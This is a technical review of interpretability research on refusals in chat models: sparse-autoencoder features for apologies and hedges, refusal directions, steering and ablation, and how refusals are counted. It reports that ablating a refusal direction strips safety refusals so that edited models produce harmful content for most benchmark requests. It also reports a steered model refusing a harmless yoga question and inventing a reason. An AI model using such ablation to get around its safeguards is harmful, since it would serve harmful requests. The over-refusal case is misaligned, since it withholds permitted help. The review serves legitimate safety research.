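# Apology, hedging and deflection features in chat models, and whether they cause refusals

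## What a refusal contains, and how a model's internal features are studied

Chat models are language models that developers have trained further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. That training also teaches them to decline some requests, either because the request counts as harmful or against policy (a safety refusal) or because the model lacks the answer (a knowledge refusal). Both kinds of refusal tend to include an apology, a hedge (a phrase that weakens a claim) or a stock phrase such as "As an AI". Researchers have found features inside these models that are active when this wording appears. Such a feature might cause the model to refuse, or it might do little more than represent the word "sorry". Most experiments on the question use open models of roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so their results may not carry over to much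 larger commercial systems.

In the short refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," the words "I'm sorry" are both the apology and the opener, meaning the first few tokens of the reply. Longer refusals add a reason, for instance that the request could put people at risk. The apology is optional, and refusals often open without one, depending on the model family. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, listed the phrases that five families of open chat models usually use to begin a safety refusal. The Yi models begin with "I'm sorry" and the Qwen models with "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", while the Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models begin with "I cannot".

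A refusal has two more parts, which don't appear in its text. The model has to distinguish this request from the ones it answers, which is the judgement of the request, and it has to settle on declining, which is the refusal decision. A model could represent a request as harmful and still comply, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) offers evidence that models encode the judgement and the decision separately. A feature that is active during "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" could belong to any of these parts, and we can't tell which from the sentence alone.

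### From the prompt to the first word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a long list of numbers, a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Writing x for the vector at one position, Arditi and colleagues describe a layer in two steps:

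x̃ = x + Attention(x at this position and all earlier ones)

next x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. Later layers depend on earlier ones only through this running sum, the residual stream, so it is the natural place to look for a refusal as it forms. Qwen3-1.7B, the small open model studied in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), has 28 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

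After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again. Each token of a reply therefore becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so if a reply opens with "I'm sorry", everything that follows depends on those words.

Chat software wraps the user's words in a chat template, which puts a marker before the request and, after it, a few tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. These closing tokens are the same for every request, which makes prompts easier to compare. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "List the steps required to build a bomb" and the same sentence with "cake" instead of "bomb". The first reply token is "I" (as in "I am sorry") for the bomb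 prompt and "Here" for the cake prompt. Because the prompts differ in only one word and end in identical template tokens, any difference in the residual stream at those last tokens is information that attention carried there from the request.

Much of the work on refusal therefore reads the residual stream at the template tokens, often at the last position before the reply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calls this the model's "decision state". Kazei gives two practical reasons for the choice. The model has generated nothing yet, so the state cannot simply reflect words it has already written, and the state is one linear step from the probabilities of the first token. That closeness to the output is also a drawback, because the vector may represent the coming word "I'm" as much as any decision to decline.

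### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in the residual stream rarely has a clear meaning of its own. The usual working assumption is that meaning sits in directions, and that the vector is a weighted sum of them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write it as

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where h is the internal state, each w is the direction of one feature (say, "is written in French") and each f is how strongly that feature is present. A network can represent more features than its state has dimensions. The directions then have to overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up traces of others.

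A small case in their survey shows why this can work. Three features are each assigned a direction in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the strengths of all three features exactly, even though the plane has only two dimensions. But if all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the state is zero, so no method of reading can distinguish this case from one where no features are present. The arrangement is useful as long as few features are present at once.

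Researchers do not know the directions in a real model beforehand and have to estimate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that they train for this purpose on the internal states of the first. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is an early application to language models, among them the very small Pythia-70M. The standard form, as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give it, has an encoding step and a reconstruction step:

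f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + b_dec

The encoder turns the state x into M activation strengths, where M is far larger than the number of dimensions. The function σ keeps most of them at exactly zero. In the simplest version (ReLU) it sets negative values to zero, while training penalises large activations; TopK keeps only the K largest; JumpReLU, the choice in Gemma Scope, zeroes whatever falls below a threshold that training sets separately for each item. The decoder then rebuilds the state as a sum of the directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each scaled by its activation. In Gemma Scope, training minimises

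‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero activations)

so the SAE gets rewarded for an accurate copy and charged for every item it uses. The constant λ sets the price.

As a made-up example, suppose the residual stream x holds three numbers and the dictionary has four items, with directions apology = (1, 0, 0), harm = (0, 1, 0), French = (0, 0, 1) and cooking = (−0.6, 0, −0.8). Suppose also that the encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, that every threshold is 0.5, and that we leave out the b terms. For x = (3, 2, 0.2), the dot products are 3, 2, 0.2 and −1.96. Only apology and harm exceed the threshold, so f = (3, 2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction x̂ is 3 × apology + 2 × harm = (3, 2, 0). The remainder, (0, 0, 0.2), is the error, which Yeo and colleagues include as an explicit term ε in x = x̂ + ε. The error matters later because an experimenter who replaces x with its reconstruction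 also removes ε, and that alone may change the model's behaviour.

Lieberum and colleagues call the items of the dictionary latents and keep "feature" for the concepts that the language model supposedly represents. Earlier work used "feature" for both, as do Yeo and colleagues, but the distinction matters because a dictionary item labelled "apology" is only an estimate of such a concept. The label usually comes from a language model that has summarised the texts on which the item is most active, so it describes when the item is active but not how the chat model uses it.

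Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, which partly explains why the same few models recur in this literature. Gemma Scope, a public release by Google DeepMind, contains more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million items. It covers every layer of the 2B and 9B models. Most of these SAEs were trained on the base models, before any chat training. Only the 9B chat model has its own SAEs, at three layers. Yeo and colleagues use base-model SAEs on chat models and report that they transfer well.

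### Steering and ablation

To find out whether a direction matters, researchers change it while the model runs. Let r be a direction of length one. Steering adds some of it to the residual stream:

x′ = x + αr

The number α sets the strength. Ablation removes whatever amount of r the state contains:

x′ = x − (x·r)r

The dot product x·r measures how far the state extends along r, and after the subtraction that component is exactly zero. Joad and colleagues ablate SAE features another way. They encode the state, set the chosen activations to zero, decode, and let the model continue from the result. In the toy case above, zeroing the apology activation gives (0, 2, 0), whereas projecting out the apology direction gives (0, 2, 0.2), because the first method loses the error term. Yeo and colleagues instead multiply the activations by a negative constant, −3 in Gemma 2 2B and −1 in Llama 3.1 8B,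 which pushes the state past zero in the opposite direction.

Steering tests whether r is sufficient for refusal. If adding r makes the model refuse a request it would normally answer, then r is enough to cause a refusal, at least in that setting and at that strength. Ablation tests whether r is necessary, since if the model stops refusing harmful requests once r is removed, those refusals needed r. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) turns these tests into two requirements for a refusal direction. The probability of refusal should rise steadily with α, and ablation should make the model answer harmful prompts it used to refuse without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. The check on harmless prompts is needed because a broken model will also stop refusing.

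Steering strengths are not comparable across models. Joad and colleagues steer Gemma 2 9B with α = 100 and Llama 3 8B with α = 2.5. A large enough push along almost any direction will disturb a model, so without a control, a steering result is weak evidence about the chosen direction. They therefore also steer with random directions and with random sets of SAE features of the same size.

Intervening on a vector can show that the whole vector affects refusal, but not which of its components do. In the toy case, suppose that r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a blend of apology and harm. Adding it with α = 5 to the neutral state (0, 0, 0.2) gives (3, 4, 0.2), which activates both features. Ablating it from (3, 2, 0.2) gives (0.96, −0.72, 0.2), which switches harm off and cuts apology to about a third. If the later layers produce a refusal in response to harm alone, r passes the tests for both necessity and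 sufficiency, even though its apology component contributes nothing to the refusal.

### The single refusal direction

Most later work starts from a result by Arditi and colleagues. They studied 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and asked whether one direction in each could switch safety refusals on and off. They found the direction by a difference of means, without an SAE. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream over each set, and subtracted one average from the other.

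r = mean(x on harmful requests) − mean(x on harmless requests)

Doing this at every layer and every template token after the request yields a pool of candidates for each model. From these, Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate whose ablation most reduced refusal on 32 further harmful prompts, considering only candidates that induced refusal on harmless prompts when added and barely changed the model's output on those prompts when ablated. At this stage they measured refusal from the probability of the reply's first token rather than from full replies. They summed the probabilities of the tokens with which that model usually starts a refusal, then took the log-odds. For Gemma, they used only the token "I".

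This shortcut could select a direction that merely represents the opening word. To reduce this risk, the researchers excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may simply block the model from writing "I" or "As". The selected direction comes from layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 10 of 18 in Gemma 2B.

They then tested the chosen direction on full replies. Ablating r at every layer and token position lowered the models' refusal rates on 100 harmful instructions and led to unsafe replies. Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions that they had answered before. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They also built the ablation permanently into the weights, which they show is equivalent, and ran the edited models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Qwen 7B produced the harmful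 content for 79.2% of requests, up from 7.0% in the unedited model, and Qwen 72B for 78.0%, up from 8.5%. Scores on common benchmarks of general ability changed by less than 1% on average, except on TruthfulQA, a test full of conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where every edited model did somewhat worse.

The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of twelve phrases, among them "I'm sorry", "I apologize" and "I cannot". A direction that only controlled politeness could have changed that count, so they also had a second model, Llama Guard 2, check the replies for harmful content. Ablating the direction produced unsafe content as well as removing the phrases, so it changed what the models did and not just how they worded it. On harmless requests there is no harmful content to check for, so the evidence rests on the phrases and on reading the replies. Asked for three benefits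 of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B under steering declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The steering caused this refusal and the model produced a reason to match, so a stated reason is weak evidence of what caused a refusal.

The claim that the direction is necessary for refusal also needs qualifying. With its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation, in this case with explicit safety rules), the edited Llama 2 70B produced harmful content for only 4.4% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 62.9% without the prompt. Something other than the deleted direction can apparently still keep that model from complying. The same system prompt made little difference to the edited Qwen models, so its text alone does not explain the gap, and Arditi and colleagues leave the matter open. They use the name "refusal direction" to describe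 what the vector does under intervention, and it might represent "harm", "danger" or something with no simple name. A blend like the one in the toy example would not be surprising, since they built the vector by comparing harmful and harmless prompts.

Later work has found more than one such direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent ones, as well as cones of directions that all control refusal. Joad and colleagues found different directions for different categories of refusal.

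### Three roles for an apology feature

Suppose an SAE contains a feature that is active when a model writes "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and inactive when it complies. The feature might cause the decision to refuse, produce or shape the wording of a refusal that other parts of the model have already determined, or merely be active at the same time without influencing either. These possibilities predict different outcomes.

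| Role of the apology feature | Steering: add it on a request the model would answer | Ablation: remove it on a request the model would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the decision | The model declines, whatever words it uses | The model complies |
| Shapes the words | The model still answers, perhaps with an apology in front | The model still declines, without the apology |
| Merely active at the same time | No more effect than a random direction of the same size | No more effect than a random direction of the same size |

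Observing the feature cannot distinguish these three rows, because it is active during refusals in all of them. Shi and colleagues make the general point by ranking six claims about a feature from weakest to strongest. The first is that the model's state carries some information about the feature. The fifth is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway the researcher has in mind, and the sixth is that an explanation based on features predicts cases it was not fitted to. They warn that recovering a direction does not by itself establish how the network uses it. Researchers can also disagree about what an intervention shows. Joad and colleagues, who use nearly the same formulas as Arditi and colleagues, say they are testing whether a direction is relevant to refusal and do not claim to establish causal mediation.

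Real results may not fit any one row of the table. A model may have several features that can each cause a refusal on their own. Removing one of them then changes little even though it was a cause, so a failed ablation is weaker evidence than a successful one. Steering can make a feature look like a cause when it isn't. The directions in a dictionary overlap, so a strong push along an apology direction may also activate a neighbouring feature that does control the decision.

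A feature that acts on the opener is the hardest to classify. It affects wording by making the model write "I'm sorry", but those words then feed back into the model and may make a refusal the likely continuation, in which case a wording feature would cause refusals indirectly. Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B into refusal openers on factual questions that the model would otherwise have answered wrongly. An experiment that stopped at the first token would have counted all the replies as refusals, but only about a third became refusals, and most of the others went back to giving an answer.

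## Telling apologies, hedges, deflections and refusals apart in text

How researchers label replies affects which candidate features they find when they compare refusals with compliant replies, and how many refusals they count after steering or ablation. If the labels in practice track the word "sorry", the search will favour features for "sorry", and removing one of them will seem to eliminate refusals even if the model still declines every request.

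### Coding the decision and the wording separately

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, based their coding scheme for refusals on pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what speakers do by saying something. Researchers in that field see a refusal as a threat to the other person's self-image, which people often soften with apologies, hedges or explanations.

The coder first decides whether the reply delivers all, part or none of what the user asked for. The coder judges this by what the reply does, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or do the reverse. If the reply delivers nothing, the coder records the reason given as inability, the developer's policy, ethics or none. "As an AI" doesn't count as a reason, so "As an AI, I cannot fulfill this request" is recorded as a refusal without one. The coder then classifies the refusal's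 wording as explicit if it directly negates the requested action ("I can't help with that") and implicit otherwise, and marks which of eleven further elements it contains, including an apology, a hedge and an offer to change the subject.

The scheme has no single label for deflection, meaning a reply that avoids a request without openly declining it. Such a reply would count as an implicit refusal, perhaps with what Li and colleagues call an "executed alternative", such as steps to secure your own account when you asked how to hack into one. But implicit refusals also include phrases like "I don't feel comfortable", which decline the request fairly openly, so the implicit refusal rate is a rough upper limit on the deflection rate. The implicit refusal rate was 22–34% for the Qwen3 models they tested and 10% or less for most others.

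### Refusals without apologies, and apologies without refusals

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 12 models, four of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 16 configurations. Most prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a standard set of requests that a model should refuse, and the rest came from real user chats. In 77% of cases the model replied without complying. GPT-5.5 labeled the responses at scale, and on a sample of 77 refusals its apology labels closely matched the human ones (Cohen's κ = 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

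Half of the models apologised in at most 4% of their refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and both Llama 3.1 models never did, while GPT-4o apologised in 94% of its refusals. Within the Qwen3 family, the rate ranged from 14% for Qwen3-8B to 61% for Qwen3-32B. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, compared with 0–4% for those from early 2026. A list of refusal phrases compiled from older models' responses may well miss many refusals by newer models.

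None of the models hedged, but the scheme counts only hedges that weaken the refusal itself, such as "I may not be able to do it", and coders leave a label off when unsure. The human-coded sample contained no hedges, so it couldn't show whether GPT-5.5 would detect one. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, marked one hedge in that sample. All the prompts were harmful and under 1% of the refusals cited inability, so the result is almost no evidence about knowledge refusals, where we'd expect more hedging.

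The evidence on apologies without refusals comes from a study of user hostility, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026). Zeng and colleagues searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from a site where people try out and compare chatbots. They flagged apologies with four text patterns, covering phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I apologize" and "I was wrong". Claude Opus 4.8 then read 60 of the flagged replies and judged 53 to be real apologies, a precision of 88.3%. Besides the apology, 30 of the 53 (56.6%) contained only a refusal or a non-answer, and the other 23 (43.4%) gave a substantive answer. Zeng and colleagues call the larger group "deflection-only", using "deflection" more broadly than this report does, because they include open refusals.

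The exact split is uncertain. The 60 replies came from the first 1.9% of the corpus, and more than half of that pool came from one model, Vicuna 13B. The judge saw each reply without the user's message, which makes it harder to tell an answer from a non-answer. When one of the researchers relabelled 18 of the replies, the share without a substantive answer was 68.8%. By either figure, a substantial share of the apologies were in replies that answered the user.

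Their pattern list for hedges, which includes words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "I think", did much worse. Only 11 of 60 flagged replies (18.3%) actually expressed the model's uncertainty. Most of the other matches were in fiction the model was writing. Anyone who used this list to look for a hedging feature could easily find a storytelling feature instead.

Models can apologize without refusing and refuse without apologizing, but how often they do so varies by model. In GPT-4o, an apology feature would be active in nearly every safety refusal whether or not it influenced the decision. In Llama 3.1, where refusals come without apologies, it's hard to see how such a feature could be necessary for refusal.

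### Keyword lists, classifiers and judges

*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing chatbots, lists three ways to detect refusals. A researcher can search replies for set phrases, run a classifier trained on labelled refusals, or ask a general-purpose language model to judge. Keyword search takes few resources, and anyone can reproduce it. Classifiers can miss refusals written in the style of an application they weren't trained on. The guide recommends checking the language model's labels against human ones.

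Keyword lists can flag replies that aren't refusals and miss replies that are. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) used a list that included "can't", and it flagged an ordinary exchange about a song called "Can't Hold Me Down". Missed refusals seem to be the larger problem. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 models to design toxin proteins and had people label 200 of the replies, of which 94 were refusals. A keyword list missed 41 of the refusals. Its overall accuracy was 77.5%, and it gave a refusal rate of 28.5%, against 47% by human count. The SORRY-Bench judge, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on human refusal labels, had an accuracy of 90.0% and gave a rate of 50%. Its errors partly cancel in the total, so its refusal rate is more accurate than its individual labels. The individual labels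 matter more for feature work, because comparing internal states depends on sorting each reply correctly.

Classifiers also detected refusals more accurately than rules in other comparisons, though the gaps were smaller. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) reports that rules flagged 24.5% of a set of Qwen replies as refusals, and a fine-tuned classifier flagged 29.5%. When people checked 100 replies on which the two disagreed, 98 were refusals. Joad and colleagues compared graders on 450 replies to XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. WildGuard, an open classifier that detects both refusals and harmful content, agreed with human labels on 96.3% of replies (κ = 0.93), and string matching agreed on 90.0% (κ = 0.80).

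A keyword list can be accurate if the replies are uniform enough. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) describes an audit of a list for questions that have no valid answer, which included terms such as "undefined" and "no solution". The audit found four false positives in 4,500 replies. The researchers have since replaced the list with a classifier. Accuracy on such a narrow task is weak evidence of how well a keyword list would work in open-ended chat.

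Some graders measure something other than refusal. Llama Guard checks whether a text is harmful, and a harmless reply isn't necessarily a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) used both Llama Guard 3 and string matching on replies to XSTest's harmless prompts. For fine-tuned Gemma models, Llama Guard usually gave the lower refusal rate. For the base model, which doesn't reliably use stock refusal phrases, Llama Guard gave the higher rate, 3.2% compared with 0.4% for string matching. The comparison used string matching as its baseline, so it shows that the two methods disagree but not which was right.

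Judge models allow finer labels, but the researcher still has to define them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort 7,376 replies into comply, refuse and ambiguous under written rules. If a harmless prompt was unclear and the model only asked for clarification, the reply counted as ambiguous. Ambiguous replies stay in the total but count as neither compliance nor refusal, so a model that asks more questions will score lower on both. Joad and colleagues used a judge with five labels, including one for refusals that treat the request as unclear ("I am not sure what you mean"), so a reply that counts as a refusal in their study can be similar to one labeled ambiguous in the other.

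### One set of replies, several refusal rates

Suppose an experiment sends a model 100 requests. The model refuses 30 with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and 15 with "That's not something I'll write." It deflects 20, for instance by describing how to spot a phishing email when asked to write one. It answers the other 35, and five of those answers begin with "I apologize for the confusion".

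A keyword list containing "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" flags the 30 apologetic refusals and the five apologetic answers, giving a refusal rate of 35%. A judge with a separate label for deflection classifies 45% of the responses as refusals, 20% as deflections and 35% as answers. The table gives the results, in percent, for three possible effects of ablating a feature.

| Effect of the ablation | Keyword list: refusals | Judge: refusals | Judge: deflections | Judge: answers |
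|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before ablation) | 35 | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Apologies vanish, nothing else changes | 0 | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| The 30 apologetic refusals become deflections | 5 | 15 | 50 | 35 |
| The 30 apologetic refusals become answers | 5 | 15 | 20 | 65 |

The keyword rate falls furthest when the ablation changes no decisions. It also can't distinguish refusals that became deflections from refusals that became answers, although only the answers give users what they asked for. A judge limited to "refuse" and "comply" has to count each deflection as one or the other. If deflections count as refusals, turning 30 refusals into deflections leaves the rate at 65%. If they count as compliance, the same change looks like 30 newly answered requests. Ablation has turned refusals into deflections in real models too, so the choice of labels can determine an experiment's apparent result.

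### Openers as a stand-in for refusals

Some experiments measure how likely the model is to begin with a refusal opener, as Arditi and colleagues did when choosing their refusal direction. This is faster than grading full replies, and it gives a continuous score, so researchers can detect a shift too small to change the reply.

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) scored prompts by the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct begins its reply with "I can't". To check the score, they generated full replies to 11,000 prompts and had a language model and human reviewers label them. Their four types of refusal include "redirecting", so a reply that steers away from the request can count as a refusal. By their account, "I can't" covers about 88% of the refusals, but the score's AUROC was only 0.764, meaning that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores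 higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

They also report that the log-probability of "I can't" is very low even for prompts the model refuses, and the cut-offs they fitted to separate refusals from answers lie between about −26 and −28. A log-probability of −26 is a chance of less than one in a hundred billion, which is hard to reconcile with a phrase that accounts for most refusals. The score is probably safer for ranking prompts than for estimating how often the model refuses.

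Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, studied models that take spoken requests, and reported the first token and the full reply separately. Their first-token measure compares two fixed lists of openers:

G = log Σ exp(z of refusal openers) − log Σ exp(z of compliance openers)

Here z is the score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The refusal list includes "I", "Sorry" and "As", and the compliance list includes "Sure", "Here" and "Yes". A positive G means the model leans towards refusing. Counting "I" as a refusal would generally be risky, since compliant replies such as "I can help" also start with it, but Foo and Lee checked it for their main model, Qwen2.5-Omni. All 300 of its stored refusals began with "I'm", and none of the 180 compliant replies began with "I".

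The sign of G matched labels of the full reply on 81% of 180 Qwen2.5-Omni outputs. Agreement was 97% when G was above 3 or below −3, but only 70% on outputs produced under ablation, where G tends to be near zero. The measure is least reliable on the outputs that a causal test depends on. Part of the lower agreement under ablation may come from the graders, because Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the normal outputs and a HarmBench classifier labelled the ablated ones.

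Foo and Lee also fitted a refusal direction on separate training prompts, ablated it in four models, and compared the change in G with the change in behaviour.

| Model | G before ablation | Change in G | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

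G fell by a similar amount in all four models, but the effect on replies ranged from large to none. Different starting values may explain some of this. Subtracting the drop from the starting value leaves G positive in Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 and negative in the other two, though this is only a rough guide because the columns come from separate runs. As with Kazei's forced openers, a change at the first token does not necessarily change the whole reply. The classifier only checked for harmful answers, so the last column would show no change if ablation turned a refusal into a harmless deflection.

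## Finding candidate features and checking what they represent

Researchers can't steer and ablate every feature in an SAE's dictionary individually, so they usually rank the features by how closely each is associated with refusal and intervene only on the few at the top. Lower-ranked features go untested, and each of the common measures of association is biased toward certain kinds of feature.

### How often a feature is active

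Joad and colleagues compare firing rates, meaning the share of prompts on which a feature is active at all. They collect prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, read the state at the last token before the reply, and compute for each feature

Δ = firing rate on refused prompts − firing rate on answered prompts

A feature active on 45 of 50 refused prompts and 5 of 50 answered ones has Δ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A feature active on every prompt has Δ = 0. For steering, they kept the ten highest-scoring features for each type of refusal, because shorter lists gave unstable results and longer ones added noise.

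This score can't distinguish features that track the decision to refuse from features that track the wording. If a model apologises in 45 of 50 refusals and in 5 of 50 answers, a feature that tracks only whether an apology is coming also scores 0.8.

The score also doesn't measure how strongly a feature is active, so a feature that is weakly active on every answered prompt and strongly active on every refused one gets 0. Kazei found a milder case in Qwen3-1.7B. The feature that promotes the opener "As" (from "As of my knowledge cutoff") was active on all refusals but also on 49% of wrong answers, which gives a Δ of 0.51. Of the seven refusal-related features Kazei lists, it ranked fourth at distinguishing refusals from wrong answers, behind features for hedging, official-sounding language and polite phrasing.

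### Similarity to a refusal direction, and attribution

Researchers who already have a refusal direction r can look for features whose own directions d point the same way. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones:

cos(d, r) = d·r / (‖d‖ ‖r‖)

This ranking reflects everything mixed into r. In the earlier toy case, r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) was a blend of apology and harm. The harm feature has a similarity of 0.8 to r and the apology feature 0.6, so apology ranks second of the four features even though it contributed nothing to the refusal. Low similarity doesn't rule a feature out. Kazei's opener feature had a similarity of only 0.16 to one estimate of the refusal direction and 0.25 to another, yet pushing along the feature turned first tokens into refusal openers, as pushing along the refusal direction did.

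Attribution estimates a feature's effect on the output instead. Yeo and colleagues start from activation patching, in which an experimenter runs the model on the bomb prompt, swaps in part of the internal state from the cake prompt, and measures how far the first token shifts from "I" towards "Here". Patching every feature separately would take too long, so they use an approximation:

estimated effect ≈ (change in the feature's activation) × (slope of the output score with respect to that activation)

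Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model then give an estimate for every feature at once. But the output score compares only two possible first tokens, so we expect it to favour features that produce the reply's opening words. Yeo and colleagues report that attribution alone often picked irrelevant features and was poor at finding ones that control refusal over a whole reply.

They got better results by combining the two methods. They took the ten features in each layer that were most similar to the refusal direction, then kept the 20 of these with the largest attributed effect. This worked on both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Similarity alone worked on Llama but failed on Gemma, probably because it favoured the layer the direction came from. They selected features on the same prompts they used for scoring, so the comparison shows which method finds influential features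 for given prompts, but provides little evidence about new prompts.

Different methods can produce almost completely different shortlists. Kazei ranked the 32,768 features of one dictionary in three ways: by running the refusal direction through the SAE's encoder, by comparing directions, and by comparing activity on refusals and wrong answers. Only the opener feature was in the top eight in all three rankings.

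### Features that are active on the words of a refusal

Another approach is to write a refusal, run it through the model and see which features are active on its tokens. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) did this for Phi-3 Mini with a refusal to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. Of the active features it lists, five mediated refusal and the others did not, so activity on a refusal's tokens is not enough to show that a feature causes refusal.

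He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same approach on Qwen3 chat models. Their example is a request for help hacking into a secure computer system, followed by the reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with hacking into computer systems." They looked only at the reply's tokens, dropped every feature active on fewer than five of them, and tested the rest to find the one that steered best.

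A search like this will tend to find features for wording. It uses only one text, an apologetic refusal, so a feature for apologies, formal tone or even computers can look as relevant as a feature for declining. The five-token minimum favours features that stay active through the sentence, as a tone feature would. The search also can't find a feature that is active only on the template tokens before the reply, where Joad and colleagues look for the decision to refuse.

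Choosing the final feature by its effect could correct for this, with a good enough measure of that effect. But He and colleagues measured it with a keyword list that includes "I'm sorry", so an apologetic answer can count as a refusal. By that count, steering with the chosen feature raised Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%. Searching over several refusals on different subjects, some without an apology, would make the shortlist more trustworthy.

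### Separating harm from refusal

Most studies compare harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. These groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so a feature that represents "this request is dangerous" will score as well as one that represents the decision to refuse. Joad and colleagues sort prompts into four groups, which allow five useful comparisons.

| Groups compared | What differs |
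|---|---|
| Harmful refused, harmless answered | Harm and refusal |
| Harmful refused, harmful answered | Refusal |
| Harmless refused, harmless answered | Refusal |
| Harmful refused, harmless refused | Harm |
| Harmful answered, harmless answered | Harm |

Suppose a feature responds only to harm, and is active on 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whether or not the model refuses. Its Δ is 0.8 on the comparison in the first row and 0 on both comparisons that isolate refusal. A feature that responds only to refusal, and is active on 90% of prompts the model refuses and 10% of those it doesn't, has a Δ of 0.8 on all three.

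Joad and colleagues ran these comparisons on Gemma 2 9B, using differences of means rather than SAE features. The direction from the usual comparison was almost perpendicular to the one from harmless refused and harmless answered prompts, with a cosine similarity of about 0.10. The two should be similar if the usual comparison mostly captures refusal. Noise doesn't explain the difference well, because separate samples for the same comparison gave similar directions (0.92 for the usual comparison, 0.77 for the harmless one). With a reference direction from XSTest, the similarity was higher but still low, at 0.39. They conclude that the usual direction reflects the contrast between harmful and benign requests and isn't a general refusal axis.

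Holding harm constant doesn't isolate refusal perfectly. Comparing refused with answered prompts, first among harmful prompts and then among harmless ones, gave two directions with a similarity of only 0.24 to 0.28. One likely reason is that the prompts still differ in other ways. Harmful prompts that a model refuses are probably more blatant than the ones it answers, and harmless prompts that it refuses often just sound dangerous, like XSTest's question about how to kill a Python process. The groups of harmful answered prompts and harmless refused prompts also tend to be small. The XSTest set had only 32 of each, compared with 161 harmful refused prompts and 194 harmless answered ones. A feature that scores well on both comparisons is therefore a better candidate than one that scores well on only one.

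Joad and colleagues used the usual mixed comparison for their own SAE shortlist because they wanted to exclude cases where the model had behaved wrongly. Their "refusal latents", including a core that recurs across types of refusal, may therefore partly be harm features. Several of the recurring latents got automatic labels that fit this reading, such as "Harmful content requests" and "Prohibited/illicit content".

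Yeo and colleagues tried to separate the two by shortlisting features for each of seven categories of harm and keeping only those on all seven lists, which left 7 features in Gemma and 10 in Llama. This removes features for particular subjects such as drugs or violence, but it would not remove a feature for harm in general.

Knowledge refusals avoid the problem because the questions needn't be harmful, but the comparison still needs controls for subject matter. Kazei compared 147 refusals with wrong answers to similar factual questions. All the refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ended, so a feature for recent dates could have looked like a refusal feature. Kazei therefore also ran the comparison using only wrong answers to questions about such events. Even so, a plain difference of means also reflected topic and date, and over the full set of questions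 it was 63° away from the direction that a trained linear classifier found.

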